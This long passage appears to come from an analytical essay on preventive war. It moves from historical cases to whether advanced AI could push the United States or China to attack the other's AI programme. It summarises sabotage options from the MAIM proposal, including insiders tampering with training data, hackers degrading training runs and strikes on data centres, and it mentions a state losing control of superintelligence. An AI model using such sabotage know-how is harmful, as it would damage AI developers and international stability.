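Bismarck shared much of his generals' alarm about France. When he learned in February 1875 that France wanted to buy 10,000 saddle horses, he saw it as preparation for war and banned the export of German horses to France. On 8 April a Berlin newspaper suggested that Germany might have to attack first. The British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, compared Bismarck to Napoleon and told his foreign secretary to explore an alliance with Russia, and perhaps with Austria and Italy, to contain Germany.

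Silverstone argues that this reaction turned Bismarck against preventive war for the rest of his career. Bismarck later wrote that other states had tolerated Germany's new power because it had behaved peacefully since 1871. An attack on a recovering France would have ended that tolerance. An attacker can win a preventive war and still end up less secure, which Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox.

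In November 1887 the elder Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, proposed attacking Russia that winter together with Austria. They pointed to improvements in the Russian army and to new fortifications and railways in Poland. Bismarck refused, and was prepared to withhold German help if Austria attacked alone. He told the future Kaiser Wilhelm II that even a victory would leave Germany between two defeated powers, France and Russia, both wanting revenge.

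Bismarck was willing to fight, and had waged three wars to unify Germany. His restraint depended on his judgement and his authority over the generals, and Wilhelm dismissed him in 1890. It also depended on the alliances of the time. By 1914 France and Russia had been allies for twenty years, so Germany had less reason to fear driving its neighbours together. The generals of 1887 were right that Germany might one day have to fight both, but that war came more than 26 years later, after Wilhelm's government had let Bismarck's treaty with Russia lapse, which helped bring France and Russia together.

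### Germany in 1905 and Britain in the 1930s

Germany had a better military opportunity in 1905 than in 1914, because Russia was too weak to help France. Germany challenged French influence in Morocco but agreed to an international conference instead of attacking. When the conference met in 1906, Austria-Hungary was almost the only country that supported Germany. Some historians think Schlieffen would have welcomed a war, but the Kaiser did not want one. German leaders also had less reason than in 1914 to think they were about to lose their large advantage, because they had no forecast as threatening as the one for 1917.

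Britain and France had much more reason to fear the future when German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March 1936, violating the treaties that kept it demilitarised. New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) recounts that many people later saw this as the lost chance to stop Hitler. Winston Churchill wrote that there had never been a war "more easy to stop" than the Second World War.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders believed the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936, but that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. The leaders wanted appeasement to delay a war with Germany until Britain was stronger, and did not expect it to prevent one. If Ripsman and Levy are right, Britain saw itself as the rising state in 1936 and, by the logic of preventive war, had reason to wait.

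Levy also reports Silverstone's argument that both governments feared that attacking in 1936 would divide their countries if the public did not consider the war legitimate, and that even a victory might leave Europe unstable. Both accounts can be true, since a government that wants time to rearm also has reason to avoid an unpopular war.

The outcome suggests that restraint is not always wise. Germany also used the delay, and by 1939 it had taken over Czechoslovakia's arms industry. But leaders in 1936 could not know how the next few years would go, and if they had won a quick victory then, nobody could have proved that it had prevented something worse.

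### Uncertainty and the cost of war now

Leaders who wait can hope that the rival's growth will slow, its government will change or a new ally will appear. If they attack, they give up these chances and make war certain. The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought that politicians rarely gamble everything for a speculative gain in the distant future. Politicians also have a selfish reason to wait, because they take the blame for a war they start, while their successors face the consequences of waiting.

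Levy thinks Brodie may have underestimated the temptation of preventive war. Waiting is also risky, and psychologists have found that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Leaders who see only bad options may choose a war they will probably lose, as Japan's did in 1941. Uncertainty can encourage an attack when the rival might be hiding weapons, as in Iraq in 2003. Uncertainty restrains leaders most when they are unsure whether a later war will come.

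### Allies and legitimacy

A declining state with potential allies has less need to fight, because it can join with others to balance its rival. It also has to worry that a war will weaken it relative to countries that stay out. Like Copeland, Levy therefore expects preventive war to be less likely among several great powers than between two. Bismarck's Germany fits this well, but the Germany of 1914 does not, since the other powers had already joined two rival groups, one of which was the threat to Germany.

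Concern for international rules probably restrains states less than concern for allies does. Some power transition theorists argue that a dominant state will not wage preventive war because breaking its own rules would split its coalition. In the 2020 review, Levy doubts that this is one of the state's main reasons, and suspects that in the nuclear age the diplomatic damage is small compared with the physical damage from attacking a nuclear power.

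Allies and legitimacy matter less if the attacker thinks it can win alone and quickly. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq despite opposition from its allies France and Germany. Sometimes allies make an attack more likely, as when Britain and France helped Israel against Egypt in 1956.

The rising state's intentions also matter. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, but the two countries settled their disputes without a war. Power transition theorists argue that this was largely because the United States was satisfied with the existing international order. Britain also faced a closer threat from Germany by the 1890s, so it had good reason not to make an enemy of the United States.

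### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller argued that declining authoritarian states had usually preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending partly on whether the rising state was also a democracy. In his view, public opinion and democratic institutions hinder preventive war against a strong opponent, but not necessarily against a weak one.

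A remark by Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister from 1935 to 1937, offers some support. He told Parliament that if he had asked the voters of "this pacific democracy" for rearmament, he would certainly have lost the election. Voters who would not pay for more weapons were even less likely to support an attack. In the United States, President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", according to the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*.

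Levy considers Schweller's claim too strong. Israel was a democracy when it attacked Egypt in 1956, and the United States was one when it invaded Iraq in 2003. A defender of Schweller could exclude Iraq because it was so much weaker than the United States, but Egypt is harder to exclude because Israeli leaders expected it to become stronger than Israel. Levy still finds it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to fight preventive wars. Their leaders need public support and are more likely than autocrats to lose office after a defeat.

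Even this weaker claim is difficult to test. Few democracies have seriously declined relative to a strong rival, and those that did often had other reasons for restraint, such as Britain's rearmament. Authoritarian rule does not reliably lead to preventive war, as Bismarck's refusals show. Schweller himself mentions that France under Napoleon III stood aside in 1866 while Prussia defeated Austria and became a much greater threat.

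### Second-strike capability

Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack give a declining state reason not to start a war, because attacking would probably lead to the state's own destruction. The state also has less to fear from its rival's growth, because it can still threaten terrible damage when its rival is richer and has a larger army. A large nuclear war could easily destroy half of what is in dispute, which is enough to rule out war between patient states in Powell's model.

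The Cold War is the best evidence for this restraint. Levy expects a rivalry between two dominant powers to be especially prone to preventive war, yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale. When the Soviet economy was falling behind in the 1980s, Soviet leaders chose reform and arms control over war. Nuclear deterrence probably made that choice much easier, but it cannot explain why the United States did not attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949.

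Nuclear deterrence takes effect only once a state's weapons can survive a first strike, so other considerations held the United States back from bombing China's nuclear plants in 1964. Deterrence also does not prevent every conflict between nuclear states. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

### When the preventive motivation has prevailed

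Comparing the wars with cases in which leaders held back gives a better idea of what matters than studying the wars alone. The table simplifies views that often differed within the same government.

| Case | Did leaders expect a later war? | Could the state offset its decline? | Expected result of attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France, 1875 | Moltke did, Bismarck was unsure | Yes, while France had no strong ally | Victory, but a hostile coalition | No war |
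| Germany and Russia, 1887 | Many did | Partly, through diplomacy | Victory, but lasting Russian hatred | No war |
| Japan and Russia, 1904 | Many did | Not in time to match the new railway | Early victories and a negotiated peace | War |
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Generals did, Bethmann was unsure | Not for long, because Russia and France were also arming | A fair chance that would soon disappear | War |
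| Britain and Germany, 1936 | Yes | Yes, through rearmament | A war before Britain was ready | No war |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Yes, if Japan seized the oil it needed | No | Early victories, then great uncertainty | War |
| Israel and Egypt, 1956 | Yes | Partly, with French weapons | Victory with British and French help | War |

In 1936, British leaders expected a later war but still waited, so that expectation was not enough by itself to make a state attack. In most of the wars, leaders also thought they had no other way to stop their state's decline. Israel is a partial exception, because French weapons had already eased its fears by the time it attacked.

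The attackers also had a serious dispute with the target or its ally and a fairly definite date by which their position would be worse. Israel expected to win easily, but Japan in 1941 was much less confident. None of them faced an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

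## Whether advanced AI would shift military power quickly and decisively

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and each probably has a second-strike capability. That should discourage either from starting a preventive war, unless advanced AI can take that capability away. Some writers expect it to, because they think the first state to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field) could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position.

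Their argument has four steps, and each needs something to be true that may not be.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | AI can do much of the research, and its help outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries |
| A small lead becomes a large one | Rivals cannot quickly copy or steal the advances, and lack the chips to catch up |
| The lead produces new weapons or cyber power | The leader can build and deploy them before its rivals respond |
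| These defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent | Almost no nuclear weapons survive and reach their targets, and the leader is confident of this beforehand |

If the first of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening, and each later step had the same chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. A decisive advantage would then be unlikely, but few governments would ignore a one-in-four chance of foreign domination. AI could also change the odds in a limited war, such as one over Taiwan, even if the last step never happened.

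### AI that speeds up AI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, could do the work of AI researchers and so help build better AI. In some economic models, this would compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Researchers call such rapid progress an intelligence explosion.

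Automating AI research would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because discoveries tend to get harder. Suppose AI ability doubles in the first 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although physical limits would stop it at some point. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third nearly 19, so progress slows.

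By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. After 11 weeks of studying internal data from the AI company Anthropic and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani 2026) reports that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration.

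The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

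If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied researchers' effective labour by much more than two. Suppose better methods used to supply 60 per cent of progress and more computing power the other 40. To double the total while computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve 2.7 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, effective labour must rise by 2.7 squared, or about sevenfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this reasoning, adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and estimates a factor of ten, though this is very uncertain. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

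The faster improvement in Anthropic's models could come from a new training method rather than automated research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same gain later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links an acceleration in three of four measures to reasoning models. A one-time gain from a new training method would not compound as gains from automated research might.

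In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss is measured before the later stages of training and shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. gw (2026) replies in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that two years of human research may have produced results all at once. This would explain a burst of progress without any self-reinforcing process.

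METR's conclusion carries more weight than these outside reconstructions because METR had direct access to Anthropic. The evidence for the first step is now fairly strong. But METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, and it is unknown whether the help AI does give will compound.

### Whether a lead would grow or disappear

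Outsiders cannot easily measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models, because companies such as Anthropic use unreleased models internally. Even a gap of a few months could matter, depending on the pace of progress. If that pace doubles, three months bring as much progress as six months did before, so a follower can stay three months behind while the difference in ability keeps growing. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes how a lead could also widen because the state with better AI can use it to do better research.

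Other researchers expect leads to stay short. Writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe saw the United States and China moving towards rough parity despite American export controls, and cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A thief can copy a finished model in far less time than it took to train, although running it on a large scale still takes a great many chips.

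Chips are much harder to copy. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips that train leading models, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to these chips and to the machines that make them, though it has changed the rules several times. The restrictions help preserve an American lead, but that lead also depends on Taiwan, which China claims and which lies about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

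A war or blockade that stopped Taiwan's chip exports would slow AI development in both China and the United States, but probably more in the United States, which has better access to the chips. China would not need to capture the factories in working order to have this effect, and it probably could not run them without foreign machines, parts and materials. But existing data centres would keep running, so the American lead would not vanish, and research on better software could continue.

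TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. As production there grows, China will be less able to slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan, so it has a window of opportunity now. This is a possible motive for war, not a known Chinese plan, and China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry even if AI had not caused the war.

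### Finding and destroying a nuclear arsenal

James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the bargaining model of war, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. It would have to let a state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of them after launch.

Missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so searchers rely mainly on sound. AI could pick out faint signals from thousands of sensors, but an attacker would still need to have the sensors built and placed across vast areas of ocean. It would then have to track every submarine at once and destroy them all before any could fire. If submarines did become easy to find in the ocean, a state could move its missile submarines into large lakes such as Baikal, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

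Mobile launchers on land are easier to see, but they move. During a missile's half-hour flight, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 25 kilometres. If it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. AI could shrink that area by tracking the launcher continuously and redirecting weapons in flight. The defender can respond with tunnels, jamming and decoys, and AI would help the defender too.

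The attacker also has to destroy every nuclear launcher and submarine. Suppose the rival has 100 of them, all hidden, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent it rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation. Fearon also argues that nobody could know these percentages. A state cannot rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal, and a simulation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct.

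Missile defence faces similar difficulties. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker can release many decoys for each warhead. Missiles that change course unpredictably are even harder to intercept. Even a defence that stopped every missile would not prevent an enemy from delivering a nuclear bomb in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances, partly because of concern about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country.

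Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as alternatives, but a state could combine imperfect versions of both. Against 500 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95 per cent would leave 25, and a defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let through two or three, which could still kill millions of people. If both were 99 per cent effective, the expected number getting through would fall to 0.05. Combining them is therefore less hopeless technically than relying on either alone, but the attacker would still have to trust two success rates it could not test.

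An attacker who used a cyberattack to disable the systems that carry launch orders would not need to find every weapon. But the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect these systems from outside networks. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would have no reliable way around such isolation. The protection is imperfect, since the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges reached an isolated network. However, that attack damaged one plant over months, while disarming a nuclear power would require blocking launch orders to its whole force at a chosen moment.

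Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined the same three threats in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* in Foreign Affairs. They also doubt that AI will remove a determined state's ability to retaliate. Their interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours is titled *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*.

### The case that a large lead would be different

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the opposing case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when a few decades' difference in weapons produced a one-sided victory. If AI could compress decades of military research into a few years, a short lead in AI could produce a similar gap in weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and imagines swarms of tiny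 drones that slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. It compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible, and that such a strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

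Much of the dispute is about how large the lead would be. Countermeasures take time to design and build. A state whose AI is a few months behind can probably adapt its submarines and missiles as threats appear, while a state facing weapons several decades ahead of its own might not know what to prepare for. Fearon objects that nobody can plan sensibly for AI if it can do anything the laws of physics allow. This is a fair complaint about policy debates, but it does not show that such weapons are impossible. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers that fanciful.

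Fearon's case is still stronger for today's arsenals and technological gaps. Aschenbrenner's examples show that a large technological lead can win battles, which is much easier than disarming a nuclear power. Neither Iraq in 1991 nor the Aztecs had nuclear weapons. The coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi tank, but an attacker that misses a few nuclear missiles may lose several cities.

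Nuclear weapons do not settle every dispute, however, and Fearon expects early users of AGI to have an advantage in fighting over territory that a nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon thinks AI would favour the defence on balance, because attackers have to cross open ground under accurate fire. If so, the spread of AI would make conquest harder and reduce the temptation to attack early, except while only one side had AI.

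### Why military power would shift more slowly than AI

Even if AI could design a weapon in a day, a state would still need time to test it, produce it and train soldiers to use it. Fearon adds that each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different interests, which greater intelligence cannot simply remove. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s, and that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. The recent acceleration makes the first assumption look less safe, but it is little evidence of how long adoption would take.

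Weisiger doubts that superior intelligence would bring easy victory even after armies had adopted it. If a defender chooses at random between two equally good positions, even a perfect strategist will guess wrong half the time. Germany's plan for defeating France in 1940 succeeded, but French and British commanders could have trapped the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. AI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan would still have been risky.

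Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones led to new defences, from electronic jamming to simple nets. A side that relied on AI-controlled machines would lose large numbers of them, and its factories would have to keep replacing them. Military success also does not guarantee political control. The United States easily defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the political order it wanted.

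Cyber power is the main exception to the slow process of producing new weapons, because software does not have to be manufactured. A state could go from a breakthrough to a usable weapon in weeks. It might suddenly be able to disrupt an enemy's communications and radar, which Fearon accepts could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a time. The enemy might never see the build-up, but it could repair its systems, and if it had similar AI, it could search for the same weaknesses first.

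For other weapons, slow production would give rivals time to find countermeasures, but also to consider a preventive war. Large gains in robotics could shorten the delay, and Fearon suspects that the country that uses AGI to transform its defence industry might gain the most militarily. Such a transformation would depend on politics and organisation as well as on AI.

### AI compared with railways, fleets and reactors

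The features that made earlier technologies dangerous appear in AI in an unusual combination.

| | Railway | Battle fleet | Nuclear programme | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | Large in one region | Large at sea | Very large | Unknown, from modest to decisive |
| Speed | Sudden on completion | Gradual | Sudden with the first weapons | Fast in research and cyber power, slower in other weapons |
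| Visibility | High | High | Mixed, because states can hide plants | Large data centres are visible, but abilities are mostly hidden |
| Ease of copying | Limited by geography | Possible with enough shipyards | Difficult | Easy for software, difficult for chips |
| Vulnerability to attack | Damaged track can be repaired | Ships in harbour are exposed | High while it depends on a few sites | Data centres and chip plants are exposed, but copies and knowledge survive |

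The most powerful AI could shift military power as much as nuclear weapons did. But its development has no clear threshold like the first bomb, and no completion date like that of the Trans-Siberian Railway. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 had fairly definite forecasts of when their positions would be worse. A government that worries about AI may not know whether the danger is one year away, ten years away or imaginary. This makes it harder to justify a war now, unless leaders settle on a date, such as the expected completion of a huge data centre.

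### Why AI is hard to count

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles. A rival can estimate how many chips a country has, but better methods can get much more capability from the same chips.

Measures of the models themselves have serious gaps. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from trial and feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also lists this omission as a limit of the measure. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into different units and train on different data (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

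Test scores measure the finished model but become less useful as models improve. In February 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, while the model behind the first ChatGPT was limited to tasks that take 30 seconds. By November METR was warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

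Foreign governments know even less than METR does. Companies keep their best models and methods secret, and METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how fast progress was accelerating. A dreadnought could be recognised from the shore, but Vaynman and Volpe write that military and civilian AI can be almost identical, so a foreign inspector might need access to industrial and military secrets to tell them apart.

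### How beliefs alone could create the motive

A declining state acts on the shift in power it expects, which may never happen. In the two-period bargaining example, war now is worth 1.3 to the declining state. If its later chance of victory stays at 0.7, it can get up to 1.6 from peace, but if its rival gains a decisive advantage and that chance falls to zero, it can get at most 1.0. The state therefore prefers war once it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive advantage. Its leaders would attack if they believed the likelihood was 60 per cent, even if it was really 5 per cent.

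Mueller considers beliefs about AI's military power more important for stability than what AI can actually do. He notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate its power, because bold claims attract investment. Foreign governments may take these claims as evidence of national strength. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

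Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when each side can misjudge the other. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would help both sides judge each other more accurately. Her argument depends heavily on openness, because a fast race in which companies hide their best models would leave governments less time to correct their mistakes without giving them better information. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, since competitors cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

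Fear of losing a deterrent can also lead a state to take risks short of preventive war. It might build more warheads, or let computers launch them if its leaders die or lose contact. Such measures could protect the deterrent but make accidental war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links beliefs about technological progress to the risks that states will take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces.

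The bargaining example also assumes that a war would do little damage, which the United States and China could not count on. So even leaders who were sure that a rival would soon dominate them would be more likely to look for a limited way to stop it, such as sabotage, and hope that the rival did not respond with a larger attack.

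## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

If the United States or China attacked the other's AI programme, the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that writers on the subject differ dramatically over how likely either country is to attack the other's programme. They have no clear precedent, so they reason from older power shifts, formal models and exercises in which players act out a crisis.

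### What leaders would have to weigh

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from RAND, set out four variables that would shape the decision:

- the power shift that leaders expect from AGI
- how effective the various ways of preventing it would be
- what each of those ways would cost
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is

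The list resembles Levy's four expectations, but Levy asked whether a state could win a war now at acceptable cost. Burdette and Demelash assess effectiveness and cost separately for a range of options. Their approach suits AI better because a state might be able to delay a rival's programme without fighting a war.

The speed and permanence of the shift matter as well as its size. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) quotes the finding that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that governments need to understand powerful AI to make sensible policy, but that the leaders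 who take it most seriously may also be the most willing to attack.

In the last of the four variables, "conflict" includes coercive demands as well as war. As in Fearon's model, a state could therefore have a reason to attack even if it were sure that its rival would never invade.

Suppose leaders think nuclear war would be three times as bad as domination by a rival, and see a 30 per cent chance of domination if they do nothing. An attack that would cut that chance to 20 per cent is worth making only if it adds less than about 3 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If it would cut the chance to 5 per cent, they could accept about 8 points. Nobody could estimate these figures well, but an attack that would reduce the risk of domination only slightly is hard to justify against a nuclear power, even when leaders' fear of domination is reasonable.

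Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The published RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

The framework explains why the overall probability is low. Leaders would attack only if they expected a decisive and irreversible shift in favour of an enemy bent on destroying them, and believed both that force could prevent it and that they could avoid a general war. In that case, in the report's words, they "might roll the iron dice". Serious doubt about any one of these beliefs could hold them back.

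A state that already had AGI might be more likely to attack than a state without it, even though the state without it seems to have more to fear. The state without AGI would have to act on a forecast about a technology that nobody had yet built. A state with AGI would know much better what the technology could do, and might use it to make an attack more effective or to defend against retaliation. It would also have a limited time to act before its rival caught up.

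Nuclear history partly supports this. Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and so did both countries that attacked Iran in 2025. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly, and Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A monopoly on AGI would make attacking China or the United States much more tempting only if the monopoly could undermine the target's second-strike capability, and Fearon doubts that it could. If it could, the state with the monopoly might get its way by threats alone.

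### Options short of war

A RAND paper on the race to AGI, which Argentina's defence university lists as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, classifies how a state might respond if a rival seemed about to win, concentrating on preventive actions to undermine the rival's AI development. It also covers how a state that had built AGI would respond to challenges to its new dominance. The danger might therefore continue after the race had been won.

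The paper suggests that uncertainty could make leaders feel strong pressure to act, because they could not rule out a disaster, or could make them refuse to take great risks while the size and timing of the danger were unclear. A government facing this uncertainty has good reason to prefer measures that it can increase, repeat or stop.

Some of these measures involve no force, such as the American restrictions on chip exports. A state could also steal its rival's models to narrow the gap, tamper with the software that trains them, or cut the power to a data centre. At the extreme it could bomb the data centres, and American strategists already discuss doing this to China, before it has AGI. In March 2026, as part of its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. There is no sign that it was trying to halt the rise of American AI, but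 the attacks showed that data centres are vulnerable.

### Why a race could provoke an attack

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. The usual argument for racing is that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the prospect of US dominance would also give China a strong reason to attack before the United States finished. China would have less reason to attack if superintelligence would not bring such dominance, but the United States would then also have less reason to race.

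The argument that an AI race would lead to war is not quite conclusive. AI might be valuable enough to compete for without being decisive enough to fight over, as is the case in most competition between great powers. The argument also requires China to share the American belief that AI would give a decisive advantage. If only the United States believed this, it might win the race without a fight, but it would be relying on China to stay wrong while American companies and officials built enormous data centres and talked about dominance.

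Katzke and Futerman also think racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it, since it might lose control of a superintelligence. They therefore describe this as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it believed the other would too. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 3q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. It should hold back if q is above one half.

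These numbers are based on the assumption that a state would be worse off racing alone than under mutual restraint. If leaders were confident that they could control superintelligence, they might value racing alone at 4. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, even if each state trusted the other to hold back. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a race is about this value.

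Promises enforced by penalties would not easily solve the problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that when survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs, because no penalty would be large enough. In a trust dilemma, however, a state has to convince its rival that it is holding back, rather than make racing unprofitable for the rival. Convincing the rival is still difficult when states can develop software in secret.

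### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect a race for dominance to provoke attacks, but they hope that fear of those attacks can prevent the race. They call their proposed form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

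Under MAIM, rivals sabotage "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They have reason to stop such a bid because the state could use superintelligence to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals might therefore target even a country they trusted completely if they thought its project was unsafe.

A sabotage campaign would begin with spying to find out what a rival was building and where. Blackmailed or planted insiders could then tamper with training data or models, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished AI performed badly. If this failed, the attacker could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step would be physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think will probably be unnecessary, and the last would be threats against targets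 unrelated to AI.

They also argue that a state could not easily protect its project. Burying a large data centre would take years longer and cost far more than building it above ground. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and insiders or hackers could still reach it afterwards.

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but the two are less alike than the name suggests.

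| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it tries to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| Main threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Loss of the AI project |
| Visibility of the trigger | High | Low |
| Time needed to recover | Decades, if recovery is possible | Uncertain, perhaps only months |

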